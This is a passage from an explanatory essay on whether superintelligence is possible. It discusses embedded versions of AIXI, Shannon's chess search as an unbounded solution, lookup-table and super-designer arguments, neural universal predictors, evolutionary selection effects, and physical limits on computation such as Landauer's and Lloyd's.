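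*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended this to solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. When players repeat a known game forever, their play comes close to an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is almost the best reply to the others. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing each side about half the time.

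When the players don't know the game, the result requires Thompson sampling, which explores more than AIXI does. Each player then becomes increasingly likely to respond almost optimally to the others. The players don't need to know at first that the others exist.

Earlier impossibility theorems don't rule this out. One assumes that every random strategy has a deterministic substitute that takes only actions the random one would take with reasonable probability, but some strategies that use the oracle's coin flips have no such substitute.

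Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI that uses one is an excellent approach to embeddedness. But they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Like AIXI, it also does not account for its own hardware, because its hypotheses are still about an environment outside the agent.

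### Agents that predict themselves

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to let one program produce both its actions and its percepts. The agent then learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI and prove that it has a weakness even in the simplest possible environment, where each percept just repeats the agent's last action. A person would notice this pattern almost at once, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of it.

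No program can produce those sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose them, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial fix. If the predictor rescales its probabilities for the next symbol so that they always add up to 1, it learns to predict every computable environment that has no randomness, whatever actions are taken. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem.

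In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine self-prediction with the idea behind reflective oracles. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's predictor is a weighted average over all the universes that programs with access to an oracle can produce, and the oracle answers questions about that predictor. The definition is circular because the oracle and the predictor depend on each other, but the researchers prove that a consistent pair exists for any prior of the kind Solomonoff used.

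They also prove that the predictor's forecasts become accurate, with probability 1, in every universe it considers, including all the computable universes and universes with other agents of this type. The proof assumes that all agents use the same oracle and the same prior. It also limits how often a program may consult the oracle, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Another version with ordinary reflective oracles removes the last two restrictions, but its oracle may return made-up probabilities for programs that never produce an answer. The agents are uncomputable in both versions.

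Predicting its own behavior can help an agent avoid the furnace room. After one visit, it can learn that it does nothing when it is hot. An agent that optimizes only its next action and predicts the rest of its behavior would then expect no reward from the room and stay out. But an agent that plans its whole future still goes back in, even after learning how heat affects it, because its plan assumes that it will take the best possible actions there.

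Embedding also makes it less clear what "best" means. Suppose an agent plays one round against a near copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. But if the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the copy will make the same choice, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

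Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own choices as evidence in this way and cooperate, whereas an agent that considers only what its choice causes would defect. Philosophers disagree about which is rational, so even a complete theory of embedded prediction would not single out one ideal agent.

Treating choices as evidence can also make dogmatic beliefs worse, because an agent may take any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent can safely change its own goals or decision procedure. They expect practical approximations to lose the grain-of-truth property, and don't know how much of the theory would still hold.

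### Bennett's charge of computational dualism

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) thinks the mistake in AIXI reflects a more basic one. Descartes held that an immaterial mind acts on a material body. Bennett argues that AI researchers repeat this error when they describe an intelligent program as if it were separate from the hardware.

Let f₁ be the program, f₂ the interpreter that turns it into behavior, and f₃ the body and world in which that behavior has results. We observe f₃(f₂(f₁)), the combined result of all three. The same program text could win at chess on one machine and produce nonsense on another that reads the instructions differently. A claim that f₁ alone is intelligent is therefore not objective. Bennett's main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's ranking depends on the choice of universal machine.

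In his alternative, the laws of nature are the interpreter, the world is what they run, and the mind is part of the world. He describes a system by its inputs and outputs and by the finite set of things its hardware can express. He defines intelligence as the ability to generalize from few examples.

To do this, a system should choose the weakest rule that fits, meaning the one that allows the most. If a learner knows that 2, 4 and 8 are allowed and 3 and 5 are not, "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit. Bennett's method selects "even numbers" because it allows more. His upper bound on intelligence combines the weakest correct rule with the hardware that leaves the most room for weak rules. No finite device can reach this bound, and he concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised".

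Bennett's objection holds against the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent in an absolute sense. But a claim about intelligence can specify the hardware and the world and still be objective. For example, whether a particular program on a particular chip designs better bridges than any engineer is a matter of fact. To show that superintelligence is possible, we need only one program that, on some machine in some world, does far better than people at nearly everything. Orseau and Ring's formula already scores programs by what happens when the universe runs them.

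Bennett's own bound also depends on a choice, which is to treat all tasks as equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would build a preference for some goals into the environment. But people care about some tasks much more than others, and a different rule may be best if tasks are weighted differently. His prediction about safety doesn't follow from the bound either, because a maximum can be unreachable whether humans are close to it or far below it.

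### Which failures would a real agent share?

AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses only because it is uncomputable. A real program running in a computable universe is part of a world that some program describes, but it can't hold a complete model of that world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) proves that an embedded agent's number of possible internal states limits its capacity. For example, a memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. A world that contains this memory and one more independent bit has twice as many, so the memory can't hold a different description of each. Any real agent therefore has to leave details out of its model, including some about itself.

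The blind spot about hardware also comes from the formalism. An ordinary computer can measure its own temperature and shut down before it overheats, and a planning program can account for how heat would disrupt its later choices. An agent could still destroy its own hardware, and this danger is hard to learn about by trial and error because a destroyed agent can't apply what it learned.

Real agents also have trouble predicting their equals. If program A runs all of program B's calculation and then takes at least one more step, A needs more steps than B. If B does the same with A, B also needs more steps than A, so they can't both finish. At least one of them has to use a shortcut, such as a rough estimate or a prediction learned from past behavior. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a trained neural network avoids this problem by predicting other agents without simulating them, though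 its predictions aren't always correct.

These limits apply to people as well. We can't model the whole world, survive every brain injury or reliably outguess an equal at matching pennies. The limits don't prevent a machine from being far better than us at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a superintelligence needs a better model of the world than ours, not a complete one.

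## Does a method that needs unlimited computing power tell us anything about real machines?

AIXI's formula requires infinite computation, so no physical machine can run it. Its defenders answer that an impossible method can still be the first step towards a practical one, and their usual example is chess.

### From Poe to Deep Blue

In April 1836, Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about a touring chess automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen had built in 1769. Poe concluded that somebody was hiding inside it. He was right, but he had taken almost all of his case from earlier writers, as Pollin showed in *April 1836 (Notes)* (1997).

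Poe also thought he could prove that no mere machine could play chess. In a passage reproduced on the website History of Information, he compares the automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argues that wheels and gears can carry out a whole arithmetic calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent may reply with any move.

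The proof fails because a machine can follow a rule for responding to each move the opponent might make, so it doesn't need to know the move in advance. Babbage later designed his Analytical Engine so that its next step could depend on the last result, and every modern computer has this ability.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described a method for playing chess perfectly. The machine would consider every possible move, every reply, and so on to the end of every game. Every game ends because the rules declare a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Working backwards from the endings, the machine could label each position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon compared the fact that every position has such a label to "an existence theorem", because nobody had a practical way of finding the right label.

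Claude Shannon estimated that a chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move and a reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰ variations. He wrote that a machine checking a million variations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but his figures give more than 10¹⁰⁶ years.

Shannon also proved that White can always get at least a draw in a version of chess where players may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position, so Black has no winning move either. The proof is complete, but reading it doesn't help a beginner play better.

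Unlike that proof, Shannon's search has a weaker version that people could use. The machine looks only a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning, for example by adding up the value of each side's pieces, from 9 points for a queen down to 1 for a pawn. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion estimates, or more than 16 minutes at a million per second. Shannon expected such a machine to play badly, so he suggested examining only the more forceful moves and following them further.

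In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. By then, computers were far faster, and programmers had found ways to search less, such as having the program abandon a line of play once it found a good enough reply for the opponent. Deep Blue still followed Shannon's basic plan of looking ahead and estimating.

### What an unbounded solution clarifies

Shannon's exhaustive search is an unbounded solution, a precise method that would solve the problem if computing power were unlimited. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* that finding such a solution makes people less confused, because they then know what kind of work the problem involves and can look for an efficient way to do it. Someone who couldn't write the program even for an infinitely fast computer, as Poe couldn't for chess, doesn't yet understand the task.

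We can expose an empty definition by trying to turn it into a program. Suppose a philosopher defines perfect chess as always choosing the move with the greatest "goodness". A programmer could write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, but would get stuck on the code that calculates goodness. Shannon's method has no such gap, because it includes an exact rule for assigning each label.

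AIXI passes a similar test, because its formula defines every number it uses. For an agent that is separate from its environment and maximizes reward, this definition is a real improvement on "an agent that does the cleverest thing".

Knowing a method that needs unlimited computing power may not help an engineer find a practical one. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, John_Maxwell doubts that chess is a typical case, and gives the example of sorting a list by trying every possible order until one is sorted. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. Knowing that you could try them all doesn't help you discover a practical method, such as sorting each half of the pack separately and then merging the halves, which takes fewer than 250 comparisons.

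Another commenter replied that trying every order is still a big step up from not understanding what sorting is. That seems right, but the step consists of stating the goal precisely and showing that it can be reached. The unbounded solution to chess also contained an outline of the practical method. We can't tell whether a solution will contain such an outline just from knowing that it is unbounded.

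We can also understand some problems without having an unbounded solution to them. A third commenter, Bunthut, points out that we understand what it means to find the input that maximizes a function, although no algorithm can do this for every function on every infinite domain.

### A ladder of computing requirements

The commenter gjm objects more directly to the comparison between chess and Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction. Shannon's method for perfect chess takes a finite amount of work, and his weaker method could run on the kind of hardware that already existed, so Shannon refuted Poe without appealing to impossible machines. Solomonoff induction takes an infinite amount of work, so someone who doubts that learning can be mechanized could reply that no possible technology could carry it out, an objection nobody could make to Shannon's chess methods.

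gjm then divides the path from ignorance to a working program into six stages and suggests that each step may be a comparable advance in understanding. He places only Solomonoff induction, at stage 1. The other entries in the table follow from the computing costs of each method.

| Stage | What the best known method needs | Chess | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No idea how to do it | Poe's position in 1836 | The position before Solomonoff and Hutter |
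| 1 | Literally infinite computation | | AIXI |
| 2 | A finite but absurdly large amount | Perfect play by searching 10¹²⁰ variations | AIXItl, with limits high enough to be useful |
| 3 | A computer made from the whole universe | Perfect play from a list of all 10⁴³ positions | |
| 4 | Several orders of magnitude more than we have | Grandmaster play by Shannon's method in 1950 | |
| 5 | Realistic resources | Weak play in 1950, Deep Blue in 1997 | Approximations of AIXI on toy problems |

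Exhaustive search belongs at stage 2 because the universe is too small to carry it out. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had checked a billion variations a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶. AIXItl is computable, but with limits on program length and running time high enough for it to do something impressive, it would need far more computation than this.

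Could a cut-down version of Solomonoff induction serve the same purpose as Shannon's weak chess program? gjm describes one that, at step N, runs every program of up to N bits for up to N steps and keeps those that fit the data. He thinks any version large enough to be useful would still need more computing power than the whole universe could provide. Another commenter disagreed and offered the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* as a useful abridged version. It lets people look up the rule behind a list of numbers, but mathematicians discovered and entered those rules, so its usefulness comes from their work and not from a search through programs.

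Even stage 1 is open to doubt. A machine that could complete infinitely many steps could work out which ordinary programs stop, and so run Solomonoff induction. But gjm notes that in a world with such machines, a good predictor would also have to consider explanations that need infinite computation. The original problem would then return, because the machine could not work out which of the programs that use infinite computation stop.

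The ladder ranks methods rather than the tasks they perform. Sorting a pack of cards by trying every order needs an astronomical number of steps, but people sort cards by hand using other methods. AIXI's place at stage 1 is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that superintelligence needs infinite computation.

### A table with every answer

The simplest argument that a machine could behave as intelligently as anyone likes is that a finite table could list all its responses. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this argument against the claim that no computer could ever pass for human in conversation. Two people will never exchange more than, say, 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of every possible conversation up to that length, with what a particular person would say next in each, is finite.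 A program can therefore contain the table and use it to talk exactly as that person does.

So computability theory can't show that machines will always fail such a test. But the table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, which contains fewer atoms than there are possible strings of 60 letters. In the terms introduced at the start, the table is logically possible and computable, but not physically possible.

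Aaronson says that anyone who still believes machines must fail the Turing test needs to make a claim about computing resources. One such claim is that any program able to pass would be about as inefficient as the lookup table. Language models have since made this very hard to believe, because they hold long and varied conversations on real computers. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the subtler idea that a program might be efficient enough to run but infeasible to find, because the search would take an astronomical amount of computation.

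Somebody also has to fill in the table. In Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a "very large and clever team" lists every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. A simple machine then finds a conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

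McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the table needn't come from a team of people. If cognitive science one day produces a working computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could turn the model into a table. The table would be an "optimized" version of the model, and McDermott sees no reason to call one intelligent and not the other. The two sides disagree about whether the table is intelligent, but on either account its answers come from something that could already work them out.

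Some people extend the argument to superintelligence by pointing to the best possible table for a given goal. Such a table trivially exists, just as the best program on a finite machine does. But to call it superintelligent, we must also assume that some series of outputs would do far better than people can.

That premise is plausible. For any unsolved yes-or-no question in mathematics, a machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even though no human has found it. A larger table could also contain the proof, if there is one. So a table with superhuman answers exists in the mathematical sense, at least for tasks where there are better answers than humans give. But nobody would say that the machine that prints "yes" had solved the problem, and we can't tell which of the two machines is right.

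A superintelligent table would be even harder to fill in than Block's. His team has to write only what an ordinary person might say. To write answers that would beat 20,000 experts working for ten years, a team would have to put more work than that into a single entry, or get the answers from a superintelligence that already exists.

### The super-designer

Stuart Armstrong's paper *General Purpose Intelligence* is about whether a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He defines a superhuman AI as one that exceeds the best human in all or almost all tasks. To argue from an impossible agent to a possible one, he imagines asking an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, to design an AI that could exist in our world. The agent would find the most effective such design. That design would work even though the agent itself could not exist, because whether a design works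 doesn't depend on who thought of it.

Imagining a designer with unlimited computing power helps separate the question of whether a superintelligent design exists from whether humans can find it. Such a designer overlooks nothing, so if it can't find a superintelligent design, there isn't one. If there is one, only human ignorance could keep us from it. But the designer can only choose among designs that physics allows. For example, the laws of thermodynamics limit any steam engine with a boiler at 200 °C and surroundings at 20 °C to turning about 38 per cent of its heat into work. A perfect designer would get as close to that limit as materials allow, but couldn't exceed it.

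Similarly, if the best physically possible agent were only slightly better than a human, the super-agent would design that one. Armstrong argues that the AI can exist in our world "if the super-agent can succeed". The argument doesn't establish whether it can, which is what someone who doubts superintelligence wants to know.

Armstrong adds that anyone who denies that such an agent could exist must also believe that evolution could never produce one, and that a rich and determined society would fail to build one even in a million years. As he acknowledges, these extraordinary-sounding claims all follow from the denial and only illustrate how strong it is, so they don't add evidence against it.

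This is a smaller problem for Armstrong than for people who use his super-designer to prove that superintelligence is possible. Unlike them, he starts by assuming that human-level AI is possible, and asks what goals it could have. If efficient agents can pursue one goal, it would be strange if none could pursue another of similar complexity.

### Approximating AIXI directly

If AIXI is to superintelligence what Shannon's search was to chess, scaled-down versions of it should do something useful. The best-known attempt is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces AIXI's two impossible steps, which are considering all programs and working through every possible future. It makes predictions by averaging over a family of simple rules that predict the next bit from the last few bits. To choose actions, it samples some possible futures at random and favours the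 actions that have turned out well so far.

The agent learned small games from experience without being told the rules, including tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards and a simplified Pac-Man. This put a system recognizably related to AIXI at stage 5 of the ladder, as Shannon's weak program had done for chess. But the agent's own rules can't express most of what a program can, so it lacks the universality that made AIXI interesting, and today's leading systems did not develop from it. Genewein and colleagues count it as progress, but write that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They add that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

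Researchers have found something similar for prediction alone. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) calls Solomonoff induction the "gold standard" but completely unsuitable for practical use. It replaces the length of the shortest program with measures that a computer can calculate quickly, such as a sequence's size after zip-style compression. For highly repetitive sequences, the number of mistakes grows roughly in line with the compressed size, and the predictor needs little time or memory.

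*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) proves that if a computer could efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit, it could also efficiently predict sequences in general. Secure encryption would rule out both, because a good cipher with a short key produces output that a short, fast program can generate but that no efficient method can distinguish from coin flips. People can't predict such output either, so this limits what a universal predictor could do but not how far a machine could surpass us.

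### Networks trained to be universal predictors

A more recent approach does most of the computation in advance, during training. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them on universal Turing machines and trained neural networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The networks never see the programs, only their output.

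A small example shows why this leads towards Solomonoff's method. Suppose two thirds of the training sequences consist only of 0s, and one third alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. To do best on average, a network should give another 0 a probability of 2/3 after seeing a single 0, and a probability of 1 after seeing 00. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities, although the network doesn't list hypotheses or eliminate them. If the training data came from a wide enough range of programs, the ideal network would approach Solomonoff's predictor, limited to programs of the lengths and running times used.

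Grau-Moya and colleagues report that networks trained on such data can learn universal prediction strategies. A later paper by many of the same researchers, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), applies this view more broadly. Genewein and colleagues draw on it to describe training a large language model on internet text as an approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit planning on top of the predictor, which resembles how developers turn language models into agents.

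No real network can have Solomonoff's full guarantee, because another program can always run the network and output the opposite of what it predicts, much as in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. A less contrived weakness is that if one kind of source makes up a millionth of the training data, a network can fail on it completely and hardly lower its average score.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) turns this into a bound. Let w be the weight of the true source in the ideal mixture, and let η measure how far the trained predictor falls short of that mixture. Up to constant factors, the ideal predictor's total error is at most log(1/w), and the trained predictor's is at most

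$$\log\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

If w is one in a million and η is 0.001, the first term is about 14 and the second is 1,000. If the source takes 100 bits to describe, w is around 10⁻³⁰, and even a tiny η makes the bound useless. The theory therefore guarantees little about a complicated world like ours when the training data come from random programs. Training on records of our world avoids much of the problem, because the world's patterns are then no longer rare in the data, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of sources in those records.

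Whether language models work this way is also disputed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they capture statistical regularities and don't search for the programs behind the data. Its experiments compared predictors that weigh up short programs with statistical predictors and a small neural network trained on the task, using 128-bit sequences generated by simple rules. Results from such a small network are weak evidence about a large one trained on the output of many different programs, so the experiments can't settle what large models do.

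Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell you how to build a combustion engine. The comparison also fits the history, since steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency in 1824. Genewein and colleagues say the theory gives some reason to think that current methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. But they consider the argument incomplete and inconclusive, and say engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone completes the argument.

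## Do brains, evolution and physics show that a superintelligence could be built?

Another argument that superintelligence is possible starts from human brains instead of AIXI. Brains exist, so the laws of nature allow human-level intelligence, and a machine might go further. AI Impacts sets out this argument in numbered steps for superhuman AI, which it defines as AI that matches people at virtually all tasks and surpasses them at some.

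### From one brain to all of them

A single brain doesn't prove that even human-level intelligence is possible in this sense, because nobody is as good as the best surgeon, the best violinist and the best tax lawyer all at once. If a brain had room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine that could do every career would need far more storage than a brain and might cost far more to run.

Humanity as a whole does meet the standard, since for every task it includes the person who does it best. Keeping eight billion people alive is expensive, but AI Impacts counts only the cost of the labour a task uses, just as someone having a tooth filled pays only for the dentist's time. Counted this way, humanity shows that a physical system can do any task as well as the best human, at the price of one person's labour.

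Brains prove only that human-level intelligence is possible. AI Impacts infers that something better is very likely to be physically possible too, because there is no known reason to think brains are near the limit and because machines have advantages over them. It grants that it has seen no careful accounting of how much room for improvement people have left. On the advantages of machines, it quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's summary of Bostrom's figures. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can tick two billion times a second, about ten million times as often. These figures overstate the chip's advantage, because billions of neurons work at once and a single tick does much less.

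### Why nobody can repeat a waterfall

AI Impacts then has to show that something physically possible is also feasible. In its Niagara Falls example, this step fails because nobody can turn the description into usable instructions, and nobody could carry out such instructions.

Inverting a hash function involves only the first obstacle. Anyone who knew the text behind a fingerprint could type it in seconds, but a 256-bit fingerprint has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so finding a matching text by random guessing would take about that many tries.

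AI Impacts argues, with good reason, that neither obstacle applies to superhuman AI. Niagara requires one exact arrangement of water, whereas any superhuman machine would do. Hash functions are designed so that a near miss looks no better than a random guess, so a searcher learns nothing from failure. But a mind with a slightly better memory usually does slightly better at something, so a designer can improve it step by step, though this doesn't prove that the steps continue past the human level.

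AI Impacts also argued in 2022 that existing AI systems already did many human tasks at some level, so it would be surprising if matching people required completely different methods. This evidence has since become much stronger. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026, AI systems had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. AI systems had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

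### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), divides the route to superintelligence into three steps, using these thresholds:

- *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades. Each holds only "absent defeaters".

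Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation will behave as the brain does. Roger Penrose objects that brains use physics no program can compute. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use the same physics. Others object that a simulation might lack understanding or consciousness, but Chalmers sets this aside because he measures intelligence by behavior alone. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

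Both arguments support only human-level AI. To go further, Chalmers needs his second premise, which he calls the extension premise. It depends on people creating AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since parents who get better at it don't have cleverer children. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. The copy could run faster, but Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

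Machine learning looks much more extendible. Developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and Genewein and colleagues attribute AI's recent success to training larger models on more data with more computing power. An opponent could still claim that humans are at the limit of intelligence, or that we can create systems as intelligent as ourselves but no more intelligent. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible, but he doesn't disprove them.

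The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original, assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total improvement will never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he expects intellectual breakthroughs to keep the gains large.

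A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban. The conclusion is therefore about what people and their machines would be able to do, which is close to feasibility. The philosopher Prinz stresses in a reply to Chalmers that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters.

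Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. If a superintelligence needed more energy than people could ever supply, and that shortage counted as a defeater, Chalmers's conclusion could still be true even though nobody could build the machine.

### The luck that observers can't see

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines in detail a gap in the argument from evolution. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who evolves and wonders about it lives on a planet where it happened. So we may not be able to tell which is true just from the fact that we evolved.

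Even a brain that arose by luck proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible. But this selection effect weakens the case for feasibility, because engineers who search for intelligence through artificial evolution might need the same luck. Emulation avoids the search by copying the brain that evolution produced, but it is harder to extend than artificial evolution.

Repeating evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation even without bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run the equivalent of 10³⁴ neurons at once. A very simple model of a neuron needs perhaps one operation per second, and a very detailed one 10¹⁰, so the total is between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ for the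 lower end, a thousand times less than their own figures imply.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Engineers could avoid much of this computation. Much of evolution's selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good way of telling which.

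How much the selection effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and almost no evidence from biology could outweigh that. But the same assumption implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like them should be certain of it, which many people find hard to accept.

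Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you instead reason as if you were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of them evolved, so your own evolution is no evidence that intelligence evolved easily, and you need other evidence to judge whether it did.

### Evidence that survives

Useful evidence comes from things that observers don't need in order to exist. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, and you initially think the two are equally likely. People could exist without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

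Clever animals outside our line of descent provide similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. Getting from primitive nervous systems to clever animals therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

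Luck could still have played a part at other points in the evolution of intelligence. In slides on the subject, Shulman points out that the last stretch, from the level of a crow or chimpanzee to ours, may have been the hard part. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had a nervous system that happened to be unusually easy to build on. We can't infer much from the absence of a second human-level species, because the first one to appear may prevent others from evolving.

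The timing of evolution suggests that intelligence probably required only a few hard steps. Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, and intelligence appeared after roughly 80 per cent of that time. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps in order, each of which would normally take far longer than the whole period. On the few planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that the last one comes this early is about 0.8ⁿ. That is 51 per cent for 3 steps, 21 per cent for 7, and about 2 in 10 billion for 100. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

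This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks picked by trial and error. Suppose people have an hour to open five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years, those who succeed will on average have opened it in about a quarter of an hour. A step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could therefore fit Earth's timetable just as well as a much easier one.

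Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the evolutionary argument, although the support is only moderate under the Self-Sampling Assumption. Engineers need to know which evolutionary steps were hard. If the origin of living cells was one of them, they can ignore it, because computers don't need cells.

Progress in AI is now better evidence than evolution on this point, because no selection effect guarantees that we would observe it. People could have evolved in a world where every attempt at machine intelligence failed. But today's systems learn from human writing, so they start with much of what evolution and human culture found. Their success doesn't show that engineers could have found intelligence without that help.

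### What the laws of physics allow

A human brain uses about 20 watts. In a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's abilities. His estimates based on how neurons work range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and physics allows far more operations per second than that.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Carlsmith asks whether dividing the brain's 20 watts by this minimum gives an upper limit on the computing needed to match it. The division gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. An ordinary chip erases many bits in each arithmetic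 operation, so the gap between this figure and 10¹⁵ operations per second is smaller than the raw numbers suggest.

Energy also limits a computer's speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The physicist Seth Lloyd uses this theorem in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to calculate that a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for a one-kilogram computer if all its mass counts as energy. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier calculated a similar limit, a quarter as high.

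The limit on memory comes from black holes. Bekenstein, in *Black holes and information theory*, imagines gently lowering a capsule of radius R and energy E into one. The capsule's entropy, which measures how much information it could hold, disappears from view. The black hole's own entropy grows as it swallows the capsule, and in the gentlest case it grows by 2πkRE/ħc, where c is the speed of light. Total entropy can't fall, so the capsule can't have contained more than this:

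$$S\le\frac{2\pi kRE}{\hbar c}$$

Dividing the entropy S by k ln 2 converts it to bits. The table gives these limits for a brain-sized object (mass 1.4 kilograms, radius 7 centimetres), along with the speed of light.

| Limit | Formula | Ceiling for a brain-sized object | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | kT ln 2 joules per erased bit | 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second at 20 watts | About 10¹⁵ operations per second |
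| Bremermann | mc²/h, where h = 2πħ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second | About 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Lloyd | 2E/πħ | 8 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second | About 10¹⁵ operations per second |
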